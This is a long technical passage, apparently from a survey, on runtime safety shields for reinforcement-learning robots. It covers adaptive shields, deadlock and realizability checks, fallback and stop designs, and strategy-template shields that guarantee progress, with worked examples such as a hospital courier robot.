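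At each step, the program selects the shields for the cells where the robot has detected obstacles, and keeps only the actions that all of them permit. This can leave the robot without any action. Suppose a junction has two exits, each with an obstacle in it, and the robot cannot stop there. Either shield alone would let the robot enter the junction, because each is based on only one obstacle, but together they block both exits. The program therefore removes the junction from the permitted positions, along with every action that could lead there. It does the same for any position this leaves without a permitted action, until every remaining position has one.

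In tests on 70 random navigation problems for each grid size, the robot never collided. Adapting the shield took from a fraction of a second to several seconds per step on average, and was up to five times faster than computing a new one. However, the simulated robot chooses a new command every 0.1 seconds, so several seconds would be far too slow for a real robot running at that rate.

The guarantee assumes that the obstacles don't move and that the robot detects all of them within its range. Everything beyond that range counts as blocked, so that the robot always has a safe option when the next shield takes over. Corsi and colleagues argue that this restricts the robot little because distant obstacles hardly affect its next action, but their simulated robot still sometimes got stuck.

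### Replacing worst-case values with measurements

A shield may also be too strict because it relies on a worst-case number, such as the weakest braking a vehicle might have. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, prove a shield safe for a whole range of values and then narrow the range during operation. One of their examples is a train at position $x$ with speed $v$, which must stop before position $e$. It can do so if

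$$x + \frac{v^2}{2b} \le e, \qquad b = \underline{\theta}B - \overline{\varphi}.$$

Here $B$ is the strongest braking the controller can command, $\underline{\theta}$ is a lower bound on the share of a command that takes effect, $\overline{\varphi}$ is an upper bound on any unwanted push forward, and $b$ is the guaranteed braking rate. The shield lets the train accelerate only if this condition will still hold afterwards. At 20 metres per second, a train with a guaranteed braking rate of 0.5 m/s² needs 400 metres to stop. If measurements raise that rate to 0.8 m/s², it needs only 250 metres, and the shield can let it accelerate for longer. The proof already covers both values, so it doesn't have to be repeated. The proof also requires that tighter bounds never turn a safe state into an unsafe one.

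Measurements contain noise, so the shield adds a safety margin to each estimate. For the average of $n$ independent measurements with normally distributed noise, the margin is

$$\frac{\sigma z_\varepsilon}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $z_\varepsilon$ is chosen so that the bound is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the margin is about $4.75\sigma$ with one measurement and $0.475\sigma$ with 100. The shield subtracts each $\varepsilon$ from a total safety budget, the probability of failure that the operator accepts. Once the budget runs out, the bounds can't tighten any further.

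Feng and colleagues compared adaptive shields with fixed ones in simulation. The table gives the average reward after training and the number of crashes the unshielded agent had while learning. Neither kind of shield allowed any crashes.

| Task | Fixed shield | Adaptive shield | No shield | Crashes without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 5.5 | 7.0 | 8.3 | 111 |
| Train on irregular tracks, precise sensor | 5.8 | 9.1 | 10.0 | 103 |
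| Train on smoother tracks, noisy sensor | 5.8 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 94 |
| Robot crossing a river | −5.0 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 4.5 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 987 |

In the river task, a robot has to find a bridge in the dark. The fixed shield can't account for where the bridge is, so it makes the task impossible. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge. In the aircraft task, the shield treats an intruding plane as hostile until observations show that it is following the collision-avoidance rules, and then permits a gentler manoeuvre.

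The guarantee now holds only with a chosen probability, and only if the designer has described the noise correctly. If the real noise is larger than $\sigma$, the margins are too small. The bounds would also be unreliable if the system selected favourable measurements, so it may not choose measurements by their values or reuse them in later control cycles. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) addresses a similar problem by using one dataset to propose a larger safe region and a separate dataset to certify it.

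A shield can also prevent the robot from collecting the evidence needed to loosen it, because the robot never observes what a blocked action does. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates its shield continually from new data and considers exploration beyond the permitted actions, which creates a trade-off between safety and learning. The river robot avoids this problem because it can look for the bridge from the bank.

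*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* learns a model with a margin for uncertainty and permits exactly the policies that are safe for every possibility within that margin. The shield loosens as the model improves. Its guarantee holds with high confidence, but not certainty.

### Rules stricter than intended

If the rule itself is too strict, the shield blocks safe actions even with a perfect model. The hospital may have written "never be in the Corridor with a person" when it only wanted to prevent collisions. In that case, it can switch to the weaker corridor rule and give up the stricter guarantee.

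If breaking a rule would be unfortunate but not dangerous, Carr and colleagues suggest using the shield for early training and then phasing it out. In six simulated tasks, they removed it after 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes. When they switched it off suddenly, the agents broke the rules 1,867 times on average during training and 502 times afterwards. When they gradually lowered the probability that the shield would act, the figures were 27 and 5. Agents that never had a shield broke the rules 3,153 times during training and 1,023 times afterwards. Phasing out the shield preserved much of the safe behaviour, but the agents no longer had the shield's safety guarantee.

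### Changing an action before the robot has to brake

Even a justified intervention can disrupt a task if the shield makes it late. In Thumm and colleagues' system, each policy action lasts several control steps. At every step, the shield checks that the robot can continue for one more step and then stop without hitting anything. If it can't, a failsafe controller stops the robot. Checking at every step lets the robot begin actions it may not be able to finish, but it can also cause abrupt stops partway through.

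A penalty for these stops proved hard to tune. On one benchmark, a penalty of 0.01 made no difference, while 0.1 taught the policy to avoid stops above all else and greatly reduced its performance. Thumm and colleagues instead check at the start whether the robot could complete the whole action and then stop safely. If not, they either replace the action with a random one that passes the check or direct the robot to a nearby position it can reach safely.

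In a simulation of a robot arm working near a person, the failsafe controller intervened in 2.5% of the trained policy's steps with the ordinary shield. Random replacement and aiming for a nearby position each reduced this to about 0.25%. Random replacement didn't reduce performance, and aiming for a nearby position reduced it only slightly. But on the other benchmarks, random replacement was less effective because it often failed to find a suitable action.

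The safety guarantee is unchanged because the original shield still checks every step. But the early check also rejects some actions that the original shield would have let the robot begin. The 2.5% and 0.25% figures count only failsafe stops, so they don't show whether the robot carried out more of the policy's proposed actions. In 2025, Corsi and colleagues replaced each rejected command with the closest permitted one, but noted that this may not be best in the long run and that finding the best replacement was still an open problem.

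## When no safe action is left

Every method of replacing an unsafe action needs at least one permitted action to choose from. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shield always has one if the robot starts inside the winning region and the world behaves as the model allows. A robot can run out of permitted actions if either condition fails, or if its designer never proved a similar guarantee.

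### How a robot runs out of actions

A shield may have no safe action left because its model is wrong. In the model from Könighofer and colleagues' wind example, wind can push the drone at most one cell diagonally. A stronger gust could push it two cells, into a cell with a building diagonally ahead, where the shield permits neither of the drone's two moves.

A faulty sensor can have the same effect even if the model is right. If the drone's position reading is off by one cell, the shield looks up the permitted actions for the wrong cell and may let the drone fly too close to a building. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep a robot out of every state marked "collision", but can't ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

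Operators can cause the problem by adding a rule during a task. Suppose the courier is waiting at the Dock under the weaker corridor rule because someone is in the Corridor. The hospital now adds the rule that the courier must leave the Dock within three steps. Because the person might stay in the Corridor, the courier is outside the new winning region, and its list of permitted actions is empty as soon as the rule takes effect. This happens even though the courier could still wait twice without breaking any rule, and the person might leave in that time. If the Corridor had been clear then, the courier could have entered it and met every rule. An operator can avoid this by computing the new winning region first and holding the rule back until the robot is inside it, although it may not be possible to delay an urgent rule.

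The robot may also start in a state where the safety controller has no available action. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) guarantees safety only if the controller has at least one available action in the starting state. If someone launches the drone from a cell with a building diagonally ahead, the controller has none, as after the gust.

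In all these cases, an empty list doesn't mean that an accident is certain. It means that the shield can't rule one out.

Some shields can run out of actions even when nothing has failed and nothing unexpected has happened. Their designers write rules about the robot's next action, and a solver looks for an action that satisfies them all while the robot is running. If the rules conflict in some situation, no such action exists. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, say that most shielding techniques have this problem and propose checking for it before the robot is deployed.

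### Checking the rules before deployment

Kim and colleagues call a shield "proper" if it has a safe answer in every situation. Write $o$ for what the robot observes, $h$ for the history that the shield stores, $a$ for an action and $\varphi$ for the rules. A proper shield exists if

$$\forall o\ \ \forall h\ \ \exists a:\ \varphi(a,o,h).$$

The condition requires that, whatever the robot observes and whatever it has done so far, some action satisfies the rules. This is the realizability question again, where the environment determines the observation and the history, and the robot chooses the action.

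Alshiekh and colleagues had already answered the question of whether a safe action will always be available for finite sets of states and actions. Kim and colleagues wanted rules about distances and speeds, which vary continuously. They use an extension of linear temporal logic (LTL) that can express such rules, but a realizability check in this language may never finish, because formulas can refer to earlier values and these references can form an endless chain.

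Their solution is to rewrite the formulas so that they look forward. Take a robot on a line at position $x$ that moves by $a$ in each step. Instead of defining its position as the previous position plus the previous move, the designer can divide the line into regions and write, for each region $r$,

$$G\big((x+a \in r) \rightarrow X\,(x \in r)\big).$$

If the move takes the robot into region $r$, it will be in $r$ at the next step. Kim and colleagues prove that a designer can always rewrite a formula in this way if the current values and the action determine the next value of each relevant quantity. The check is then certain to finish. This condition excludes robots whose motion has a random component that is relevant to the rules.

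They tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot that had to reach a target without a map. The robot measured the distance to obstacles with 23 laser beams, and each action was a turn followed by a move forward or backward. One set of rules prevented collisions. For example, the robot could not turn right if any beam detected an obstacle closer than a threshold calculated for that beam, and it could not move forward farther than the free distance ahead.

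A second kind of rule was meant to stop the robot from going back and forth (livelock). The shield stored the robot's most recent positions and actions, rounded to the cells of a grid, and blocked it from repeating a stored action in the same position. Each stored action leaves the robot with one fewer option there, so the rule can cause deadlock. The table shows how often deadlock occurred in 500 test runs when the designers had not checked the rules first.

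| Actions stored | Runs with an empty list, 3 action cells | 5 action cells | 30 action cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

With a coarse grid and a long memory, the robot ran out of actions in two-thirds of the runs. With 30 cells it never did, but the realizability check showed that the configuration with 100 stored actions still has situations in which no action satisfies the rules. This is probably because the memory can hold more actions than the grid has cells, so a robot that stayed in one place could eventually use up every cell. An engineer who relied on testing would probably have accepted this configuration along with the other two in the last column.

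Five hundred runs without a failure are weaker statistical evidence than they seem. At 95% confidence, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.6% per run, or six in every 1,000 deliveries.

On the other hand, the check may be too cautious, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, because it covers every combination of observation and history, including those the robot could never reach. It proved that a situation with no safe action exists, but not that the robot could get into it. A designer who rejects every configuration that fails may therefore shorten the memory or refine the grid unnecessarily, though this is much less serious than deadlock during a delivery.

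### What a proper shield did for the task

For the navigation tests, Kim and colleagues used a configuration that had passed the check. They tried it with two fully trained policies, two partly trained ones, and one of the fully trained policies without its laser readings. In this last case, the shield could still use the laser. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the robot reached its target, averaged over five sets of 100 runs.

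| Policy | Collisions without a shield | Success without a shield | Success with collision rules | With the rule against repetition added | With the nearest safe action as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained A | 3 | 87 | 87 | 90 | 92 |
| Fully trained B | 3 | 88 | 87 | 90 | 90 |
| Partly trained A | 1 | 77 | 76 | 79 | 80 |
| Partly trained B | 4 | 85 | 85 | 87 | 87 |
| A without laser readings | 78 | 22 | 40 | 47 | 69 |

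The collision rules alone prevented every collision, but they raised the blind policy's success rate only to 40%. Most of the crashes became time-outs instead. The other 60% of runs ended without a delivery, and Kim and colleagues report that the robot typically oscillated until time ran out.

The rule against repetition raised success to 47%. Replacing an unsafe action with the safe action closest to it in turning speed, instead of any safe action the solver found, raised success by another 22 percentage points (last column). This gain was three times as large as the one from the rule against repetition, and the change added no new rule that could leave the robot without an action. For the four policies that could see, the shields changed success by only a few points. The standard deviations were two to five points, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

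With the rule against repetition, the blind policy collided in about 1% of runs, even though the shield was proper. Kim and colleagues attribute these collisions to the robot's limited view and say that more laser beams would prevent them. An obstacle can sit between two beams, where no rule about beam readings applies to it. The realizability check proves that the robot can always obey its rules, but obeying them may not prevent every collision. In a second simulation, where four robots crossed paths and could observe each other completely, the shield reduced collisions from 35–49% of runs to zero and raised success from 53–66% to at least 93%. This result fits the limited-view explanation, although the task was different.

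A proper shield also has to find its safe action in time. Kim and colleagues limit how long their program can search for the nearest safe action. If the search takes too long, the program falls back on any safe action. They list guaranteed real-time response as an open problem.

### Choosing a fallback

Checking the rules in advance can't protect a robot from a gust missing from the model. Könighofer and colleagues therefore say that designers must define a fallback for states outside the winning region, such as braking, landing or taking the safest available action. Other designs intervene earlier, while the robot still has a safe option. The table compares the main designs.

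| Design | Trigger | Action | Guarantee | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop or brake | No permitted action | Halt or land | Safe if the robot has room to stop and can safely stay there | Ends the task, and may come too late |
| Least risky action | No permitted action | Take the action with the lowest estimated risk | None beyond the lowest risk in the model | The model may be what failed |
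| Verified backup controller | The policy's next action could take the robot beyond the backup's reach | Run the backup | The robot can always return to a safe set, if the model holds | Someone must design and verify the backup |
| $k$-stabilizing shield | The policy's command would leave the winning region | Replace it, then return control within $k$ steps | The rules hold and the interruption is short | May not exist |
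| Admissible shield | The same | Replace it, then return control as soon as possible | The rules hold | The interruption may never end |

**Stopping.** Braking after the list of safe actions is empty is often too late to prevent a breach. The train in the earlier example needs 400 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If the shield detects the problem only 300 metres before the limit, the train will pass the limit at 10 metres per second. The failsafe controller of Thumm and colleagues avoids this by taking over while there is still room to stop.

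**Taking the least risky action.** A game treats all losing positions alike, but a model with probabilities can rank them. Let $x_h(s)$ be the lowest achievable probability of reaching a bad state from $s$ within $h$ steps. It is 1 if $s$ is already bad. Otherwise $x_0(s)=0$ and

$$x_h(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s,a)\; x_{h-1}(s').$$

The fallback takes the action with the lowest risk. In one cell of the drone example, flying east always causes an immediate crash, while flying north causes one only if the wind diverts the drone. If the wind diverts one move in 20, flying north has a 5% risk of an immediate crash.

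A designer without probabilities could instead choose the action that delays a forced breach longest. With the three-step deadline and a person in the Corridor, the courier would then wait, because entering the Corridor or the Passage breaks a rule at once. If the person leaves during the next step, the courier is back inside the winning region and can cross. This works because the person isn't trying to force a breach. Both methods are less reliable after a model error, because they rank actions using the model that has just proved wrong.

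In a Simplex architecture, a capable but unverified controller drives the robot until a monitor detects that a simpler, verified backup must take over. Some predictive filters also store a complete safe manoeuvre. At each step, the filter looks for a short plan that begins with the policy's action and ends somewhere the robot can safely remain. If it finds one, the robot takes the first step and the filter stores the rest. If it finds none at the next step, the robot follows the stored plan. The robot always has an action available, as long as it starts with a valid plan and moves as predicted.

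Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, apply this idea to machines whose equations of motion nobody knows in advance. Their backup controller steers towards a resting state $x_{eq}$ with the command

$$u = u_{eq} - K(x - x_{eq}),$$

where $u_{eq}$ is the command that holds the machine at rest and the matrix $K$ sets how strongly the controller corrects each deviation. Around the resting state is a region that the machine never leaves while the backup is in control. The policy may go outside this region, as long as the machine remains "recoverable". This means that after one more action by the policy, the backup could bring it back into the region within $N$ steps without breaking a safety rule on the way. If the machine is not recoverable, the backup takes over immediately.

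The shield predicts the machine's path with a statistical model learned from data, which also estimates the possible error in each prediction. It requires recovery to succeed with probability at least $1-\varepsilon_t$ at step $t$. If the $\varepsilon_t$ add up to $\varepsilon$, the probability of any breach is at most $\varepsilon$. For example, an operator who accepts a total risk of 1% over 1,000 steps could allow 0.001% per step. A larger $N$ gives the policy more freedom, up to a point, but computing time grows roughly in proportion to $N$.

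This guarantee depends on someone supplying the backup controller and its region, the machine starting inside that region, and the learned model estimating its own errors well. The calculation also approximates the uncertainty at each step with a bell curve. Goodall and Belardinelli contrast their design with the earlier model predictive shielding, which needs no learned error estimates but assumes that the designer knows the environment and that it contains no randomness. Neither design offers much protection against events outside its assumptions.

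### Returning control after an intervention

The last two designs in the table deal with a different problem, which arises when a planner works through a list of commands without checking where the robot is. Suppose the courier's planner issues the commands "Corridor" and then "Ward", but the shield replaces the first with "wait" because someone is in the way. The robot can't carry out the second command, because it is still at the Dock, which isn't next to the Ward. The shield has to keep changing commands until the robot is where the planner's list assumes it to be. In these two designs, "recovery" means returning control to the policy, not bringing the robot back into the winning region.

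After a wrong command, Bloem and colleagues' $k$-stabilizing shield may change the planner's commands for at most $k$ steps in a row, including the current one. The shield can't determine which correct command the planner should have issued, so it tracks every position that a correct command could have led to and narrows these down as more commands arrive. The method first looks for a shield with $k=1$ and raises $k$ if none exists. For the traffic-light controller, it found one with $k=1$ in a fraction of a second.

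The limit depends on errors being rare. If the planner makes a second mistake during the $k$ steps, the shield enters a fail-safe mode and stays there. It still enforces the safety rules, but no longer minimizes the number of commands it changes. Bloem and colleagues mention a variant that restarts the count instead, though a suitable shield is then less likely to exist.

For some tasks, no value of $k$ works. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer et al., 2019) describes a surveillance drone that must leave a restricted zone within two steps. An operator tells it to stay at waypoint 12, which is inside the zone, so the shield sends it on to waypoint 15. The planner continues as if the drone were still at 12 and next sends it to 13. There is no direct route from 15 to 13, so the shield directs the drone to 14. If the operator then calls it back to 12, the drone is still one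 waypoint behind. After a single mistake, an unlucky series of commands can keep it behind forever. The courier has the same problem, because a person who stays in the Corridor can delay it for any number of steps.

An admissible shield gives a weaker guarantee. When it can guarantee to return control within a fixed number of steps, it does so in as few as possible. Otherwise, it chooses the change that would let it return control soonest if the planner's later commands happen to help. For example, if the drone is at 14 and the planner's list has it waiting at 13, the shield can move it to 13 so that its position matches the list again. The shield can also handle further mistakes before it returns control. Humphrey and colleagues argue that this approach is reasonable because operators and planners aren't trying to defeat the shield.

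Both designs enforce the safety rules throughout, so both need a realizable set of rules and a robot inside the winning region. They can't help a robot that already has no safe action left. A simpler remedy for many robots is a planner that reads the robot's actual position before each command.

### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is the most common fallback for machines on wheels, but it can itself cause harm:

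- A drone falls if it cuts its motors. It can hover only until its battery runs out, and landing requires clear ground below.
- A balancing humanoid falls if it loses power, possibly onto the person whose approach triggered the stop.
- A robot that freezes while holding a hot pan may leave it over a burner or beside a child.
- A robot that halts in a doorway can block people who are trying to leave a burning building, just as a driverless taxi that stops in traffic can block an ambulance.

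In each case, the robot must first reach a state where it can safely stay. The designer can write this requirement into the safety rules. For example, the hospital could require the courier to be out of the Corridor within two steps of a fire alarm. The shield would then let the courier enter the Corridor only if it could get out in time. Another rule could forbid a kitchen robot to lift a hot pan unless a free surface is within reach. Such rules give the robot a safe fallback, but they restrict it before anything has gone wrong.

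IEC 60204-1, the general standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest under control but leaves the power on. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, so it always ends with the power off. A protective stop, which a safety device such as a light curtain can trigger automatically, may leave the power on if the system monitors the machine to make sure it stays still.

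Cutting the power to an arm bolted to the floor is usually safe once the brakes hold. A balancing robot would first have to sit or kneel, which takes time and space. It can't simply use a category 2 stop either, because it has to keep moving slightly to stay upright.

The main standard for industrial robots, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1*, dates from 2025 and doesn't cover the hazards of a robot arm moving around on a mobile platform. According to the proposal for a new ISO standard on balancing robots, no existing ISO standard covered industrial mobile robots of this kind, whether on legs or wheels. The resulting draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, defines them as robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". In June 2026 it was still a committee draft, an early stage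 at which national standards bodies comment on the text. The German standards body DIN lists a parallel project, begun in January 2026, to adopt it as a European standard.

Even when finished, this standard will cover few of the cases above. It applies to industrial workplaces where public access is barred or restricted, which leaves out hospitals and homes. It also excludes flying robots and loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as molten metal. A second part, on installing these robots in a particular workplace, is to follow.

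Several organisations are writing rules for humanoids, and IEEE (2025) warned that without a common approach their requirements could be fragmented or conflicting. Suppose one standard required a humanoid to cut its power whenever a person came close, and another prohibited it from falling near anyone. Because a standing humanoid can fall when it loses power, a shield that enforced both rules would let it stand up only where nobody could approach it.

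## Guaranteeing progress under a shield

Under the weaker corridor rule, the courier can wait at the Dock forever even if the Corridor stays clear all night. A safety shield can't prevent this, because at each decision the courier has waited only a finite time and could still deliver later.

Adding the goal to the game doesn't guarantee progress. A robot that never leaves the winning region keeps its safety rules but may never reach its goal. The Dock, for example, is in the winning region for the rules and the goal together because the courier can deliver from there, but the courier can also wait there forever. Kim and colleagues' blind robot timed out in much the same way, moving back and forth without hitting anything.

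### Turning the goal into a deadline

A designer can replace "eventually deliver" with "deliver within $k$ steps", which turns the goal into a safety property. The game then counts steps, as it did for the three-step deadline at the Dock, and the shield blocks every action that could make the delivery late.

The assumption that the Corridor is clear again and again does not limit how long any single wait can last, so it needs a numerical bound too. Suppose the Corridor is clear at least once in any ten consecutive steps. In the worst case, the courier waits for nine steps, enters on the tenth and reaches the Ward on the eleventh, so the shortest deadline it can guarantee is 11 steps.

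A longer deadline leaves the policy some freedom. If the deadline is 20 steps, the shield can let the courier pass up a clear Corridor at step 9, because the next chance will come by step 19. At step 10, the next chance might not come until step 20, which is too late. From step 10 on, the shield blocks waiting whenever the Corridor is clear, so the courier delivers on time even if the policy always proposes waiting.

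Counting steps makes the game larger. If the robot makes one decision per second, a 30-minute deadline multiplies the number of positions by up to 1,800.

If the designer picks a deadline of ten steps, no shield exists. A deadline that fails during a delivery, for example because somebody stays in the Corridor for 25 steps, is harder to handle. In the game, late delivery and no delivery count as equally bad, but late medicine is usually better than none. The fallback should therefore drop the deadline, keep the corridor rule and have the robot continue to the Ward.

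### Keeping the goal within reach

A designer who can't justify a deadline can have the shield block only actions that make the goal unreachable. For example, it would keep the courier out of a storeroom whose door locks behind it. The policy still has to reach the goal without the shield's help.

This works if the policy explores enough. Suppose the goal is never more than $L$ moves away, nothing interferes with the robot's moves, and the policy always gives every permitted action a probability of at least $p$. In any $L$ steps, the robot then has a chance of at least $p^L$ of following a shortest route. The probability that it still hasn't arrived after $m$ such periods is at most

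$$(1-p^L)^m,$$

which approaches zero as $m$ grows. The robot reaches its goal "almost surely", meaning with probability 1. This is weaker than reaching it "surely", in every possible run, because an endless run of waits remains possible.

Almost sure arrival can take a very long time. The average is at most $L/p^L$ steps. If $p = 0.1$, this bound is 200 steps for a goal two moves away and 100 billion steps for a goal ten moves away. Many robots would arrive far sooner, but that is not guaranteed. If the policy never proposes entering the Corridor, $p$ is zero and the courier may never leave the Dock.

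In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026) tested a shield of this kind on a simulated lunar lander. They trained the lander to touch down safely anywhere and then placed a landing pad at random. Without a shield, it landed on the pad in 10.5% of 200 runs. A shield that only blocked it from leaving the area or landing off the pad raised this to 31%, but landings on the pad took longer on average, 8,082 steps instead of 5,868.

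More random exploration may not help much either. In grid-world tests, the same researchers compared their method with a policy that took more random actions. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) write in an earlier version of the paper that the robot following this policy wandered aimlessly and reached its goal "accidentally". It rarely visited the goal, even when they let it give up more of its reward.

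### Preserving the policy's own progress

A shield can also prevent progress that the policy would have made without it. Suppose a controller grants two resources at once whenever a client makes a request, but a safety rule permits only one grant at a time. A shield could enforce the rule by always granting only the second resource, but then no client would ever receive the first, which the controller would have granted repeatedly without the shield.

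Some earlier shields, including versions of the $k$-stabilizing and admissible designs, avoid this problem by preserving liveness. Their designers add a condition to the game requiring the shield's outputs to meet the liveness goals if the controller's own outputs do. The condition does not apply when the policy makes no progress by itself, so if the courier's policy always proposes waiting, a liveness-preserving shield can let it wait.

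A 2019 design by Guy Avni and colleagues combines a policy with a liveness goal. According to Anand and colleagues, its enforcement strength is fixed, and it can't accept new goals while the robot is running. They couldn't test it against their own method because the software isn't publicly available.

### Strategy templates

To enforce progress, a shield needs to know which actions count as progress. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, record this information in a strategy template, which has three parts:

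- **Unsafe actions**, which the robot must never take.
- **Co-live actions**, which it may take only finitely often.
- **Live groups**, which are sets of actions. If the robot keeps returning to states where a group applies, it must take some action from that group again and again.

Phalakarn, Pruekprasert and Hasuo (2024), in *Winning Strategy Templates for Stochastic Parity Games towards Permissive and Resilient Control*, extend templates to games with chance and express each part in LTL. For a move from $u$ to $v$, the first two conditions are

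$$G(u \rightarrow \neg X\,v) \qquad \text{and} \qquad F G(u \rightarrow \neg X\,v).$$

The first forbids the move always, and the second forbids it from some point on. For a live group $H$, the condition is

$$\Big(\bigvee_{(u,v)\in H} G F\,u\Big) \rightarrow \Big(\bigvee_{(u,v)\in H} G F\,(u \wedge X\,v)\Big).$$

For the courier, entering the Corridor while a person is there is unsafe, and so is entering the Passage while carrying medicine. The two live groups each contain one action. One is entering a clear Corridor from the Dock, and the other is moving from the Corridor to the Ward. If the hospital also wanted the courier to eventually stay at the Ward, leaving the Ward would be co-live.

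The algorithm finds live groups by working backwards from the goal. It first collects the actions that lead directly to the goal, or to a position from which every route leads there. It then collects the actions that lead to the positions it has already covered, and continues until it has covered the whole winning region. In the worst case, this takes no longer than the standard method for finding a single winning strategy.

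The courier's template allows any finite number of waits at the Dock but not endless waiting, because its conditions apply to the run as a whole. The template therefore doesn't determine when the courier must stop waiting, so that limit has to be set by something else during operation.

In the simplest method, the robot excludes unsafe and co-live actions and takes the remaining ones in turn, one each time it returns to a state. At the Dock, the courier would wait once and then enter the Corridor. This guarantees delivery but ignores the policy's preferences.

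Templates also make adapting to faults easier. If the hospital drops the passage rule, the live group at the Dock contains both routes. When cleaners close the Corridor, the courier can still satisfy the group by taking the Passage, and nobody has to solve the game again.

Combining goals is less reliable. Suppose a robot must eventually stop visiting room $b$, and must also either keep returning to $b$ or eventually stay in room $a$ forever. It can meet both goals by staying in $a$. But the template for the first goal allows only finitely many moves towards $b$, while the template for the second requires infinitely many. In a small game of this kind, the 2023 algorithm wrongly reports that no solution exists.

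This seems to be rare. Anand and colleagues report that their program found the full winning region in all 1,400 benchmark games. When they added goals one at a time, the program took 91 milliseconds on average, compared with 208 for an established solver, but it exceeded the ten-second limit on two games, while the other solver stayed within the limit on all of them.

### STARs

*Follow the STARs* builds "strategy-template-based adaptive runtime shields", which require a policy that gives each action a probability. The shield adjusts these probabilities at every step. If the robot isn't making progress, the shield gradually increases the chance that it will.

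Let $\mu(a)$ be the probability that the policy gives to action $a$ in the current state. The shield first calculates

$$\mu''(a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a \text{ is unsafe},\\ \mu(a) - \gamma\,c_a & \text{if } a \text{ is co-live},\\ \mu(a) + \gamma\,c_H & \text{if } a \text{ belongs to live group } H,\\ \mu(a) & \text{otherwise}. \end{cases}$$

Here $c_a$ counts how often the robot has taken $a$ in this state, and $c_H$ counts how many times the robot has been in a state where group $H$ applies since it last took an action from the group. The enforcement parameter $\gamma$ sets how much each count matters, and an operator can change it while the robot is running.

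The shield then turns these values back into probabilities in three steps:

1. It replaces negative values with zero and divides each value by their sum.
2. It removes every action whose probability is now at or below a threshold $\theta$.
3. It divides the remaining values by their sum again.

The threshold is what makes progress certain. Without it, waiting would become less and less likely but would always remain possible.

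### How long the courier can wait

Suppose the Corridor stays clear, and at the Dock the policy waits with probability 0.9 and goes with probability 0.1. After $n$ idle visits, meaning steps on which the courier could have gone but waited, the value for going is $0.1 + \gamma n$. The value for waiting is still 0.9, so the two add up to $1 + \gamma n$. With $\theta = 0.1$, the shield rules out waiting when

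$$\frac{0.9}{1+\gamma n} \le 0.1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{8}{\gamma}.$$

This happens after 160 idle visits if $\gamma = 0.05$ and after 16 if $\gamma = 0.5$. The shield also works with a policy that always waits, where the value for waiting is 1 and the limits are 180 and 18 idle visits.

The courier could also enter the Corridor and turn back. Entering resets the counter at the Dock, but the second live group has its own counter, which resets only when the courier moves on to the Ward. Suppose the policy turns back from the Corridor with probability 0.9 and moves on with probability 0.1. The table shows how long the delivery takes with $\theta = 0.1$.

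| | No shield | $\gamma = 0.05$ | $\gamma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average idle visits before entering the Corridor | 9 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| Most idle visits before entering | No limit | 160 | 16 |
| Average steps to the Ward | 110 | 34 | 12 |
| Most steps to the Ward | No limit | 26,082 | 306 |

The worst case is much longer than the average because the limits multiply. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the courier can turn back 16 times, and it can wait 16 times before each new attempt. On a route with ten stages, the worst case could be extremely long.

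The threshold can also delay progress. On the first visit to the Dock, the probability of going is exactly 0.1, so the shield removes this action and the courier has to wait. A lower threshold avoids this but lengthens the worst-case wait. With $\theta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, the shield would rule out waiting only after 1,780 idle visits.

If the threshold is too high, the shield may remove every action. With $\theta = 0.1$, this would happen in a state with ten equally likely actions and no counts yet. The designer can prevent this by keeping $\theta$ below 1 divided by the number of available actions. The same problem occurs if the policy gives an unsafe action a probability of 1, because every action then has a value of zero. Anand and colleagues deal with this case by adding a small probability to every action before the shield makes its adjustments.

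### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorem is that every run that starts in the winning region and follows the shield meets the specification, either surely or almost surely. The designer chooses between these two guarantees when computing the template. The sure version treats chance events as an opponent's moves, while the almost sure version treats them as random. Neither version requires knowing their probabilities.

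The other theorems concern how far the shield changes the policy's behaviour. For any fixed number of steps, the designer can choose $\gamma$ and $\theta$ so that any sequence of events compatible with the specification is almost as likely as it was without the shield. The designer can also make the long-run average difference between the policy's probabilities and the shield's as small as desired, but only if the template has no unsafe or co-live actions. One such difference is in the courier's chance of waiting, which after four idle visits with $\gamma = 0.5$ has fallen from 0.9 to 0.3, a difference of 0.6.

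If every state is in the winning region, the shielded policy can also come arbitrarily close to the original policy's discounted reward, which gives less weight to later steps. A similar guarantee for average reward over an endless run also requires the robot to be able to keep moving between the places that earn reward and the places that meet the goal.

A final theorem sets a minimum on how often the robot visits its goal. On a map with 100 states, the designer can guarantee any frequency up to 1% of steps, provided that the robot can surely meet the specification.

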